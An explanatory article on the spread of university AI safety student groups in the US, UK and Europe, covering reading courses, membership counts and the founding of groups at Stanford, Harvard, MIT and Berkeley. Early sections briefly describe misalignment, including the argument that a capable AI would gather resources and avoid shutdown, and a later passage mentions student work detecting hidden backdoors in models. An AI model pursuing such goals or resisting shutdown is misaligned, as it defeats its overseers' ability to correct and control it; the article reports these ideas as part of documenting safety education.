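# The spread of AI safety student groups at universities in the US, UK and Europe

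## What AI safety student groups do and where they began

AI safety student groups are student-run university clubs whose members study, and hope to reduce, the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do serious harm. They mostly recruit students at the start of term, take them through a short reading course, and then help the keenest move into research, policy work or a first job in the field. Many began inside campus chapters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many still teach from a reading course that began in the Cambridge chapter in 2021.

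### The concern about advanced AI

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, into three groups. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the report. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's command. Systemic risks are effects on society at large, such as changes to jobs. Some of these harms are already happening, and Bengio and colleagues judge that others remain uncertain but could be severe.

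Student groups worry mostly about the severe and uncertain end of that range. *Our Mission*, by the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard, is fairly typical. The group's members fear that someone will use AI to design a deadlier weapon, that people will hand so many decisions to machines that humans can no longer control events, or that an AI will learn goals in training that conflict with human values and act against people to pursue them.

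The last of these fears, misalignment, can arise from the way AI systems are trained. Developers train a modern system by rewarding whatever scores well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. If the measure misses part of what the developers wanted, the system learns to score well in ways nobody intended. Researchers call this the outer alignment problem. Even with a good measure, the system may learn some other goal that happened to earn high scores during training, which is the inner alignment problem. Either fault is a nuisance in a weak system. The argument that misalignment could be catastrophic also relies on the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help achieve nearly any goal.

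People who work on AI safety usually divide it into technical and governance work. Technical work is research and engineering on AI systems themselves, including alignment (getting a system to pursue the intended goals), interpretability (working out how its inner parts produce its behaviour) and evaluation (testing it for dangerous abilities). By March 2023, students in the Harvard group had worked on ways to detect anomalous behaviour in AI systems and to find the components responsible for a specific behaviour, The Harvard Crimson reported. Governance work concerns the laws, policies and institutions around AI. Students in Harvard's policy reading group discuss how a regulator could audit a leading system for dangerous capabilities, and whether mechanisms in computer hardware could keep malicious actors from building such a system.

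### A group's year

Groups advertise at the start of the year because students fill their timetables within weeks of arriving. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv report that mailing lists for particular degrees and majors worked best at Georgia Tech, in Atlanta, in 2024–25, followed by the campus's digital displays and word of mouth. A new group may also hold a launch event. Lucy and Josh write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that four organisers with uncertain funding drew more than 50 people to theirs at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver.

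Applications then open for the introductory fellowship, which despite its name is a reading group. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, its autumn 2026 fellowship lasts eight weeks from late September. About ten fellows and two facilitators meet weekly over dinner in the group's office, and there is no homework. They start with the direction of AI development and the evidence for misalignment, then discuss how it could cause harm, and finish with technical approaches, policy and careers. Applicants need no background, though the organisers especially encourage people with machine learning experience to apply.

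Georgia Tech's AI safety group seems to find nearly all of its active members through its fellowships, though most fellows don't stay involved. It received 150 applications for its technical fellowship in autumn 2025 and accepted about 58, according to the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. That year's technical cohorts finished at roughly half their starting size. The year before, Yixiong and Parv had estimated that fewer than one fellow in five became an engaged member, while more than nine in ten of the group's organisers and engaged members had once been fellows.

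Members at MIT get 24-hour access to the office, computing resources, weekly research discussions and small-group conversations with people who work in the field. The MIT and Harvard groups hold a weekend retreat every semester, where students have replicated published papers and built transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, from scratch. Georgia Tech has a reading group for graduate students that draws about eight people, talks that drew a median of about 45 people in person in spring 2026, and trips to Washington and to a research conference in Berkeley. Nearly all groups hold frequent socials. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide from late 2024 that pools the views of organisers from 13 groups, recommends holding one every week or two.

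Research is harder to arrange because few professors work on AI safety, which makes mentors scarce, and undergraduates run out of time. Organisers at Georgia Tech supervised six projects themselves and expect only two to produce something publishable, both far behind schedule. Most organisers who contributed to the 2024 guide would rather send members to outside programmes such as SPAR, MARS and MATS, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers, and focus on what only a local group can do.

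Much of this referral happens in conversation. The leaders of the Georgia Tech group hold about four one-to-one meetings with newcomers each week. They credit such meetings for several of their best results, including a member who became chief of staff at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They count more than 15 members who took up paid fellowships or full-time posts in 2025–26, which they call an outlier year. By spring each year, organisers who are about to graduate have to find successors.

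The groups at Georgia Tech and MIT are also among the larger and better equipped. The group at UBC is probably more typical. In its first term, 58 people applied to the introductory course and the organisers accepted 32, while a weekly policy reading group averaged five people.

### Effective altruism and AGI Safety Fundamentals

The reading course at the centre of AI safety student groups took its form, and much of its early audience, from effective altruism (EA). Scholars at Oxford first formalised EA, and *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts the number of followers in the tens of thousands across more than 70 countries. They look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, which has led them to malaria nets, factory farming, pandemic preparedness and AI alignment. The movement estimates that a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds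 of thousands or even millions work on making AI more powerful. EA's university chapters already used an introductory "fellowship" of weekly small-group discussions as their standard way to bring people in.

AI safety had nothing comparable. Around 2020 the usual advice to a beginner was to read everything on a specialist web forum, or to talk to researchers. In Cambridge the only regular activity was a discussion group that took a paper or blog post each week, and it suited nobody very well. Newcomers lacked the background and stopped coming, and experienced members kept explaining the same first ideas. In November 2020 Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge talked this over with Richard Ngo, who studied the alignment problem at Cambridge and later worked at OpenAI, and Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum. It became AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a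 loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

Ngo's syllabus opened with an optional week on machine learning. The first half covered the reasons for concern, including what AGI might be, how a system's goals could differ from those of its makers, and how catastrophe might follow. The second half covered proposed remedies, including training AI on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, and interpretability. One week covered governance. Participants met for 90 minutes at a time in groups of about five, each with a facilitator, and could finish with a project of their own.

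Erwan and Ngo first tried the course in early 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups, partly to train them as facilitators. Erwan expected about 50 applications for the second round that summer, but more than 250 arrived, possibly because much of the world was under lockdown. EA Cambridge accepted 168 people into online groups, and about 120 of them attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Participants reported an average 10% increase in their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety, but only 83 returned the form, and they gave their "before" and "after" answers together after the course had ended. The evidence of demand was stronger. EA Cambridge added a full governance track for early 2022 and offered its materials and advice to any local group that wanted to run the course. BlueDot Impact, an organisation Erwan co-founded, later took over the course.

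Local groups took up the offer quickly. In the first half of 2022 nine of them ran the alignment course, at Oxford, Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern, MIT, Harvard, Stanford and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Most of the hosts were EA chapters. Even a new chapter could run it. Georgia Tech's, founded in August 2021, took 33 people through the course between February and April 2022. The organisers wrote to university mailing lists, described the programme as a look at current research in deep learning, and gave a copy of *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to everyone who filled in a one-minute form. About 30 of the 33 had no previous contact with the chapter. Around 15 said afterwards that they planned to work in AI safety.

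### Michael Chen's case for AI safety groups

Michael Chen, an organiser with EA at Georgia Tech, drew a general argument from that spring. Chen held that AI might threaten humanity's survival within decades, because systems trained to maximise an objective often find harmful ways of doing so, and leading companies were building ever more general systems while investing little in making them safe. The field therefore needed many more people, in policy, security and operations as well as research. Universities were full of able students who had not yet settled on a career, but the great majority had never heard of AI safety and hardly anyone was telling them about it. Chen knew of more than 80 EA groups at universities but only 16 groups of any kind with substantial AI safety activities, though there were about 30 of the latter by November 2022. Starting also took little time, since an organiser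 with a couple of hours to spare could advertise the online course from Cambridge.

Chen also suspected that EA was an awkward label for the work, because it doesn't suggest computers or AI to an average computer science student, but doubted that this mattered much. Mukobi, who planned the group at Stanford that year, felt more strongly. Mukobi argued that people can work on alignment without an EA outlook, and that some who would be good at it find EA off-putting.

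Chen named two main risks of organising. A clumsy organiser could make AI safety sound absurd and put good people off it. Worse, a student might come away excited by the power of AGI, forget the warnings, and go to work on building it. Chen suggested trying things on a small scale and asking other organisers for comments before emailing a whole university. Chen also advised people not to organise if they would have to give up key technical experience, or if they were much better suited to AI safety work than the students they might recruit. Critics of the Cambridge course had also feared that it would spread enthusiasm for AGI. Its organisers answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and later that ChatGPT had made AGI so familiar that one more course could add little.

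The weakest step in the argument is the one from hearing about AI safety to working on it. Fifteen out of 33 people is a striking share, but these were plans at the end of a course, and students who sign up for such a course may already lean that way. Josh, at UBC, started with much the same hope as Chen, that strong arguments alone would change many careers. He checked this by having participants rate anonymously how far they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The ratings barely changed between the first session, when 22 people answered, and the last, when 16 did. These numbers are too small to settle much, and about seven people who had taken part in the group's activities did go on to work in the field.

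### What counts as a group

The term "AI safety group" is most useful for student-led university clubs whose names refer to AI safety or alignment. The Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative is a clear example. Its organisers state its purpose in the University of Toronto's club register as researching and mitigating long-term risks from advanced AI through policy and technical work. Others use broader definitions, so two counts of the groups can differ even if each is accurate. Chen counted EA chapters that ran a serious AI safety programme. The Pathfinder Fellowship, which supports group leaders, admits groups devoted to AI policy, AI security or the welfare of AI systems (*Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*).

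The term "student-led" also applies only loosely. MIT AI Alignment is a recognised student group, but its membership is open to independent researchers in the Boston area. The founders of the UBC group avoided official club status because of the paperwork. At Oxford and Cambridge, full-time staff who had already graduated helped run the groups in 2022.

General AI clubs cater to students interested in AI for any reason. One is Oxford's Artificial Intelligence Society, which Nigel Shadbolt praised in Cherwell's *Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford* (2025) when he became chair of the university's AI programme. In summer 2024, the society's safety and governance team left to become the Oxford AI Safety Initiative. AI ethics clubs tend to focus on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Almost all the organisers polled for the 2024 guide thought safety groups should work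 with ethics clubs, but they were wary of joint introductory courses that would blur the focus on catastrophe. The same tension can arise within a single group. At UBC, the founders welcomed every concern about AI, and soon most of their members wanted to talk about present-day risks instead of extinction.

Faculty research centres differ from student groups in that professors run them and their main work is research. When Mukobi planned the Stanford group, one reason for using the word "alignment" was to avoid confusion with the existing Stanford Center for AI Safety. Students at Oxford, Harvard and Stanford started the first groups separate from EA between January and the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

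## Counts of groups in directories and support programmes

Universities around the world probably had between 80 and 100 AI safety groups in 2026, up from about 16 in 2022. Nobody keeps an official register, so the figures come from people who run, fund or list the groups, and these people count different things.

The organisers' guide of late 2024 counts about 70 groups worldwide, up from nearly zero a few years earlier. Most later figures come from Kairos (2026), a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 that mentors and funds organisers. It first did this through its Fieldbuilder Support Program, and since 2025 has done so through the Pathfinder Fellowship. Kairos also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, whose staff look for students willing to start groups at strong US universities that lack one. Volunteers maintain *Communities*, the AISafety.com directory of places where people interested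 in AI safety can meet.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | Groups with substantial AI safety activities, including EA chapters | An organiser at Georgia Tech |
| November 2022 | About 30 | The same | The same |
| Late 2024 | About 70 | AI safety university groups worldwide | Organisers' guide |
| Spring 2025 | About 50 | Groups in the Fieldbuilder Support Program's network | Kairos |
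| By 2025 | Over 35 | Universities where that programme had ever supported organisers | Kairos |
| Autumn 2025 | 51 | Universities with a Pathfinder fellow | Kairos |
| Autumn 2025 | Nearly 100 | Groups in the "global network" | Kairos |
| March 2026 | About 80 | University groups in the directory, some of them inactive | *Communities* |
| July 2026 | 37 | Top 100 US universities that have a group | AI Safety Seeding Initiative |
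| About September 2026 | Over 100 | Organisers in Pathfinder per semester | Kairos |

### Why the figures do not form one curve

There is no good evidence for the dip in the table's counts. Read from top to bottom, they seem to show the number of groups rising to 70, falling to about 50 and then doubling within months.

Pathfinder's 65 fellows in autumn 2025 came from 51 universities in 11 countries. The figure of 51 leaves out groups that applied and didn't get in. It can also miss some of the strongest groups, because Kairos lets experienced organisers who don't need a mentor apply for grants without joining the fellowship. It can include a few groups that don't exist yet, because some fellows have only a plan to found one. The directory's university groups are in about 20 countries, nearly twice as many as Pathfinder's, which also suggests that the fellowship reaches only part of the field.

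The figure of 35 is a running total of universities where the Fieldbuilder Support Program has helped an organiser, including any whose group has since folded. Kairos also gives running totals of over 120 organisers supported and over 40 groups incubated.

The "network of ~50" from spring 2025 is harder to reconcile with the 70 groups estimated a few months earlier. The figure comes from a sentence in a job advert about whom the programme supports, so Kairos may have meant only the groups it was in touch with. The two estimates may also use different definitions of a group.

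The newest figure is for individual organisers, and several can come from one university. Pathfinder grew from 15 organisers (fellows) per semester to more than 100. In autumn 2025 there were about five fellows for every four universities, so at that ratio 100 fellows would cover roughly 80 universities.

"Nearly 100" is the only one of Kairos's figures that is clearly meant to cover the whole world. Kairos used it in a hiring post in autumn 2025, saying the network had grown from "a few dozen". The same words appear in *Head of Groups*, a Kairos job advert with a September 2026 deadline. It is more likely that somebody reused the sentence than that growth stopped for a year, because Pathfinder was expanding so fast. In a June 2026 job listing on the EA movement's *Opportunities Board*, a summary written by an AI system mentions more than 100 university groups for which Kairos is the fiscal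 sponsor, meaning it holds and administers money for them. Because an AI system wrote the summary, it is weak support for a total above 100.

### The United States, Britain and continental Europe

The directory is the best source for regional figures because it names each group and usually its university. It also includes city meetups, online servers and shared offices. The counts here exclude those and cover only groups that focus mainly on AI safety and either name a university or describe themselves as student groups. In March 2026 there were at least 38 such groups in the United States, 4 in the United Kingdom and 16 in continental Europe. About 20 more were elsewhere, including groups in Toronto, Santiago, Lagos and Hanoi.

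The 38 American groups are at 37 universities, since Yale has one group for alignment and another for policy. The universities range from MIT, Stanford and Princeton to Sonoma State University in California and Berea, a small college in Kentucky. The directory's volunteers rate 14 of the groups "very active".

The four British groups in the directory are at Oxford, Cambridge, Durham and Edinburgh, and all but Edinburgh's have the top activity rating. The Cambridge group includes professionals as well as students. Four is probably an undercount, because a directory of AI safety communities can easily miss activities run inside EA chapters. The 2022 list of groups with substantial AI safety activities had five British entries, and at three of those universities (Warwick, Imperial College London and the London School of Economics) the activities took place inside EA chapters.

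Six of the 16 continental groups are in the Netherlands, at Groningen, Delft, Tilburg, Amsterdam, Utrecht and Nijmegen. Germany has four, Switzerland two, and Sweden, Norway, Spain and Italy one each. The count excludes groups in Eindhoven and Maastricht, whose entries don't mention a university. It also excludes groups that combine students and professionals, which are organised by city in Frankfurt, Berlin, Paris and Stockholm, and by country in Hungary and Poland. Including all of these would make the European figure considerably higher, but it would no longer cover only student groups.

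Continental Europe seems to have started later. The 2022 list has 11 American entries, five British, one Canadian and none from the continent. (That makes 17, although its author, an organiser in Atlanta, counted 16.) The author may have known less about Europe, but a rise from none to 16 is large enough that some of it must be real growth.

In July 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative found that 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States had a group. Within the top 30, about 200,000 students were at a university without one. The directory also lists 37 American universities, but the match is a coincidence because the two lists differ. The directory includes Berea and Sonoma State, which are unlikely to appear in any top 100, as well as the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California (USC), which the initiative treats as having no group.

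The initiative's founders compiled their data by hand, and they have a reason to look for gaps because their job is to fill them. But they name 36 priority schools, including Duke, Johns Hopkins and New York University (NYU), so outsiders can check at least that part of the data. The counts also depend on how a group is defined. NYU's EA chapter, for example, was on the 2022 list, yet four years later the initiative counts the university as having no AI safety group.

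This work produced no equivalent figure for the UK or continental Europe. When a reader asked whether the project was only for the US, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative replied that it had initially focused on the US, partly because of limited capacity, and was now moving towards working globally.

### Dormant and unlisted groups

Student groups can disappear over a single summer, and a directory takes a while to reflect the change. Robertson, one of the directory's maintainers, writes in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* that such lists generally become outdated. The maintainers plan to review every community every three months, correct errors whenever they hear of them, and perhaps ask organisers for updates every six months.

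The volunteers keep some dormant groups in the directory and label them. The student groups at Würzburg in Germany and Waterloo in Canada are "inactive", while those at Pennsylvania and USC are "semi-active". Even "semi-active" seems to overstate activity at Pennsylvania. In *Help (re)start AI safety at UPenn*, Hazem (2026) appealed in August 2026 for people to organise, run a fellowship or help with a newsletter.

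Removing every group with either label lowers the US count from 38 to 36 and the continental European count from 16 to 15, and leaves the UK count at four. Some groups labelled "active" may also be dormant, since a label may be months old and organisers who have graduated have little reason to report that their group has closed.

Groups missing from the directory are harder to find. When volunteers announced its forerunner, *aisafety.community*, a commenter had a list of about 40 university groups, most of which had no public online presence. The volunteers now accept such groups, and at least 18 entries are marked "no website", but someone has to tell the volunteers that a group exists.

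University club registers can help with dates. UC San Diego (2025) lists AI Alignment at UC San Diego as created on 10 September 2025, with five students as principal members, and the group was in the directory by March 2026. Registers can't supply a complete count, because groups like the one at UBC, whose founders avoided official status, would not appear in them. A group may also meet for months before it registers, so its registration date is only the latest likely start.

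### ChatGPT and the timing of growth

The obvious explanation for the growth is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which gave almost every student access to a capable AI system. The number of groups has more than doubled since then.

The first groups, at Oxford, Harvard and Stanford, started in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Georgia Tech also dates its AI Safety Initiative to 2022 and names Gaurav Sett as the founder. ChatGPT did not cause the rise to about 30 active groups by that November either. Part of the rise may reflect better information, because readers of the first count had been asked to report missing groups.

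Most of today's groups started after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If about 30 were running then and about 80 are in the directory now, at least 50 have started since. The real number is probably higher, because most of the early 30 were EA chapters rather than separate AI safety groups. Yale's AI policy group started in 2023, according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*, and San Diego's started in 2025.

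AI news seems to bring in members. In autumn 2025 Yale's alignment group admitted 25 students to its fellowship after receiving far more applications, and the policy group took on more than 40 fellows. Kairos received 6,000 applications for one 2026 round of SPAR, its remote research programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said recent events, such as the appearance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had sparked their interest. SPAR is also open to non-students, and Kairos says more of the applications are now of lower quality, but better advertising alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

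The AI Safety Seeding Initiative argues that a student normally starts a group only if they already know about AI safety despite having no group to learn from, have heard that support exists, and are willing to accept burdens such as long hours and the discomfort of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus. This argument also justifies the initiative's own existence, but the figures are consistent with it. In July 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, 63 of the top 100 American universities, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, still had no group, although their students had access to the same chatbots as everyone else.

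Outside help grew over the same years. Tzu Kit Chan, who advises the initiative, has helped to start or mentored more than 50 groups, mainly in the US. Kairos says it has incubated 40 or more groups, which would be about half of those in the directory if they all survive. Some of their founders would no doubt have gone ahead anyway, and some may have become interested in AI through ChatGPT. The first groups were founded before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have caused them. For later groups, founding dates can't separate ChatGPT's influence from that of money and mentoring.

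## Founding and growth at Stanford, Berkeley, Harvard and MIT

The groups at Stanford, Berkeley, Harvard and MIT all began in 2022, mostly among people who already knew one another. Stanford's group split off from an effective altruism chapter. Harvard's followed a term of campus outreach about threats to humanity's survival, and MIT's grew out of Harvard's. Less is known about how Berkeley's began, but within a year its organisers had adopted a research programme from Stanford and opened it to students elsewhere. Almost all the numbers available for these groups come from their own organisers, often in posts or applications where they also asked for money, staff or mentors.

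### Stanford's split from its EA chapter

Stanford Effective Altruism had been focusing more on AI for about a year before the split. Its organisers invited guests who worked on AI to their open Monday dinners, held a party to watch Rob Miles's videos on AI safety, and spent a weekend on the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In spring 2022 they also ran the alignment reading course from Cambridge. Gabriel Mukobi, one of the organisers, writes that many of the chapter's core members became more interested in AI, but that the organisers also noticed three problems.

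The chapter's usual recruitment missed people who cared about AI. When the organisers advertised an alignment speaker on email lists, many students they had never met came to dinner. Some of them had known about the chapter's introductory EA fellowship and decided not to apply. Members who already thought AI was the most pressing problem in the world didn't feel they had the skills or openings to do anything about it. Meanwhile, some people felt that the chapter no longer had room for causes other than AI.

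That spring the organisers decided to move the AI activities into a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA, pronounced "sigh-uhh"). The EA chapter could then go back to comparing causes, and the new group could advertise to students who had no interest in EA. The separate name addressed the complaints about recruitment and crowding out, but it did not by itself help members who lacked skills, and much of what Mukobi planned next was for them. The split was also incomplete, since Mukobi's profile on the EA movement's forum lists Mukobi as co-president of both groups.

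Mukobi published a plan for the new group in July 2022 and credited many of its ideas to Michael Chen at Georgia Tech and Alexander Davies at Harvard. The organisers planned to recruit widely, put newcomers through a reading group, and then coach those who stayed, the "core members", until they found work in the field.

Mukobi also estimated that an organiser with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight, hold five half-hour individual meetings and run one event. That would support 16 newcomers and five core members, so four organisers could support 64 newcomers and 20 core members. The estimate leaves out the recruiting before each term, which Mukobi thought was most of the critical work. Mukobi advised against trying the plan at a university unless it had an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers.

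The student group also needed credibility because its cause sounded odd. Mukobi hoped to gain it by placing the group under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which supports student research on catastrophic risks, or under the Stanford Center for AI Safety. By July 2023, SERI was sponsoring the group, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

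On 15 June 2023 Mukobi added a note to the top of the old plan. Mukobi thought the first academic year had been "quite successful", but said the group had "diverged significantly" from some of the plans and didn't explain how. *Empowering AI Governance*, an application Mukobi wrote soon afterwards for funding to cover graduate school costs, gives some idea. It describes a community of more than 100 active core members, with three alignment classes, a supervised research programme, paper discussion groups, hackathons, a research symposium and a retreat with other universities.

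A hundred core members is five times as many as the plan expected four organisers to support. Many more people may have been helping to run the group, or "core member" may no longer have meant someone an organiser met regularly. Mukobi also cited the number as evidence of management skill, which is a reason to count generously.

It is unclear what Stanford AI Alignment does now, and the last firm figure for its membership is three years old. In June 2026 its page on the EA movement's forum had no upcoming events and a mission statement nearly word for word the one Mukobi quoted in 2023. The lack of events means little, because the Berkeley group's page shows none either and that group is plainly active. A volunteer-run directory of AI safety communities still listed the Stanford group in March 2026. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog,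 2026) gives MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, but not Stanford, as examples of reading groups that had become strong sources of talent. Since these were only examples, the omission is weak evidence of decline.

### Harvard's paper-reading group

Davies told The Harvard Crimson that the idea for the Harvard AI Safety Team came from doing machine learning research and encountering the argument that increasingly powerful systems might seriously endanger humanity. Davies wanted to create the intellectual community that was missing.

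Davies and the other founders could build on earlier outreach at Harvard, where students had just spent a semester giving away copies of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and running reading groups and weekly dinners. The founders wrote individually to people they knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. The group met on Monday evenings in spring 2022 for dinner, a research paper and a discussion.

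Three months later it had about 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering a career in AI safety. The share was high because the founders admitted only people considering such a career. They also put research first and said fairly little about catastrophe, because they wanted alignment to attract people as an interesting technical problem as well as an urgent one. Mukobi's plan for Stanford, by contrast, was to reach as many students as possible and use the reading course to filter them.

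### The joint fellowship of autumn 2022

Harvard soon tried large-scale recruitment too. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which organisers of both groups wrote at the end of 2022, describes how one weekly meeting of about 15 Harvard and MIT students grew into two large organisations in three months. MIT had hosted the Cambridge reading course earlier that year, but MIT AI Alignment took shape as a group during this expansion.

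Most of the growth came from a joint introductory fellowship that Sam Marks organised. More than 230 people applied, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote their update.

It is fairly normal for a reading group to lose half its members, and Georgia Tech's technical cohorts later shrank by about as much. The online course from Cambridge kept a larger share of its participants in 2021, but many of them were under lockdown and had fewer other things to do.

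The organisers advertised on the mailing lists and Slack channels of advanced mathematics and computer science courses, and asked members to message friends directly. All but one of the reading group leaders had done research on the topic, and most were PhD students. When a reading worked poorly for a group that met early in the week, the organisers tried to replace it before the later groups met.

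The organisers thought the order of the syllabus was one cause of the losses. Many fellows named recent work on interpretability as their favourite part, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left, so they planned to bring technical material forward. That may well have helped, but the praise came from fellows who had stayed for those weeks, and those who left might have wanted something else. A Stanford organiser who read the update wondered whether groups of ten were too big, though MIT has kept to about that size.

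Two smaller reading groups on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants. The same Stanford organiser suspected that these people were already keen on governance.

The fellowship also took time from the organisers' other work. They had planned to spend the term on machine learning skills and research, but received more good applications than they expected and changed their plans. They paired 20 students with research mentors, but only started in late October, and most of the students got little research done. One organiser guessed that there were six to ten projects and that almost none of the students had done research before. For some projects, the organiser had told applicants that the work would probably be useless for alignment and was meant to teach them how to do research.

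### Why MIT lost more fellows

Attendance fell much more at MIT than at Harvard, though the organisers didn't publish separate figures. They were still working out why. Their guesses were that MIT had no office, that its programme started later in the term, that fewer fellows had joined with friends, and that MIT students might dislike reading groups. MIT's organisers had also put off meetings for experienced members until late in the term, which left newcomers with less of a community to join.

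The Harvard group had opened an office that autumn and held almost all its meetings there. Organisers no longer had to find a room every week, and the office made a new club look serious. Members also did their own research there, so fellows who came for a reading group met people who already knew the field. A weekly social in the office gave them another chance to meet. At MIT, meetings moved between classrooms, and anyone who wanted to keep talking afterwards had no obvious place to go.

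The organisers were confident that the office produced many more of these conversations. I find that easy to believe, but the office may not explain the difference in attendance, because MIT's programme also started later and had fewer groups of friends in it. MIT planned to open its own office in February 2023. Comparing attendance there before and after the move would give much better evidence than comparing two universities in one term.

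### Harvard and MIT since 2023

In December 2022, Davies and three others, including Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run the groups' retreats, founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) to support AI safety work by students in the area. The student groups could now get help from staff who didn't have classes to attend. *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* advertised full-time jobs and a winter machine learning bootcamp.

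The Crimson reported that by March 2023 the Harvard group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, with roughly 50 other students in its fellowship. Membership had therefore grown by about 20 since the previous summer. If all 20 came through the autumn fellowship, about 15% of the people who enrolled in it became members, which is close to the estimate at Georgia Tech that fewer than one fellow in five becomes an engaged member. The true share could be higher, since some fellows may have joined the MIT group instead.

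The Harvard group later renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research*, a post by the group, reports that members had released more than 24 technical papers and works on governance since June of that year. Members had spent the summer in San Francisco, London, Washington and elsewhere, so the count is better evidence of members' ability than of how much research the group itself organised.

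The group has also become more established within the university. *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025), a student handout from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which researches technology and society, lists AISST alongside the centre's labs and legal clinic as a community of technical, law and policy students. In spring 2026, AISST offered separate technical and policy fellowships, and students could take both. Applicants to the technical fellowship needed to know the basics of machine learning, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, whereas MIT's introductory course is open to complete beginners.

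MIT AI Alignment reports the largest figures of the four groups. In 2026 it claimed more than 300 active members, over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace, and 43 papers by members and alumni. But the university's club register listed 127 members and three officers in October of that year.

Both membership figures could be right. The group admits people from outside MIT, who may never join through the university's website, and it doesn't define "active" where it gives its figure. Applicants for membership fill in a form that takes about an hour, and the board considers each case. The Slack figure is the least informative, because people can stay in a workspace for years without reading it. By any of these counts, the group is far larger than the weekly meeting of 2022.

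MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* lists seven executive board members, nine other organisers and the physicist Max Tegmark as faculty advisor. It describes CBAI as the parent organisation of the MIT and Harvard groups. The groups still share much of their work. The MIT group sends students who want a policy course to the Harvard group's course. The winter bootcamp continues as CAMBRIA, which teaches students to reproduce machine learning papers and requires only Python and introductory linear algebra.

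The retreats have also grown. In autumn 2022 the groups held two, and 85 different people attended. Teal's *Workshops and Events Lead*, a 2026 advert for someone to run the retreats' successors, describes five workshops a year in Essex, Massachusetts, each with about 40 participants and ten guests. The plan was to increase the number of workshops to eight a year. Five workshops provide about 200 places a year, though the same student may take several.

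### Berkeley and the SPAR research programme

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) started its reading group in autumn 2022. *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023), an account by the program's organisers, gives no earlier date and doesn't name BASIS's founders or mention a parent group.

BASIS soon offered a course on AI safety through DeCal, Berkeley's system for student-taught classes. Anyone without a background equivalent to the Cambridge reading course could join a research project if they took the class at the same time.

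BASIS first ran its research programme, SPAR, in spring 2023. Its organisers thought student groups had a good standard way to introduce people to AI safety but nothing comparable for the strongest students afterwards. Other groups had tried small research programmes but had run short of mentors and organisers' time. A few weeks before term, BASIS asked researchers in the San Francisco area to propose projects and list the qualifications each would need. One organiser expected three to five proposals, but twelve researchers each sent one.

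The organisers advertised the projects to Berkeley students and, through a separate application, to everyone else. Mentors chose their own students, often after an interview. They accepted 17 of the 34 applicants from Berkeley and 21 of the 62 from outside. Mentors saw the Berkeley applications first, so the higher acceptance rate isn't evidence that Berkeley's applicants were better. Berkeley students could earn university credit for the work through the group's faculty advisor, Stuart Russell.

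Judging by the list in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley*, the projects differed a good deal in ambition. Marius Hobbhahn, who later went to the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, supervised attempts to detect hidden backdoors in small models. Asa Cooper Stickland's project examined how far language models can identify gaps in their own knowledge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic had students work on open-source software to learn research engineering skills.

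One organiser did most of the work, largely because urgent emails between applicants and mentors were hard to hand over. The group hadn't applied for funding, partly because it had heard that similar programmes couldn't get any. As a result, it couldn't promptly reimburse students for computing costs. Once the projects were running, the organisers had little to do, which saved time but meant they didn't always know when a project was going wrong.

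Stanford's group already had a Supervised Program in Alignment Research (SPAR) when BASIS started its own at Berkeley. The Berkeley organisers thank Mukobi and Aaron Scher for the materials and the name, and also drew on a similar scheme at Oxford. Berkeley's contribution was to open the programme to people outside the university, who made up more than half of the first intake. The organisers planned a fully intercollegiate round with the Stanford and Georgia Tech groups for autumn 2023. SPAR now belongs to Kairos, and one round in 2026 drew more than sixty times as many applications as the 96 that BASIS handled.

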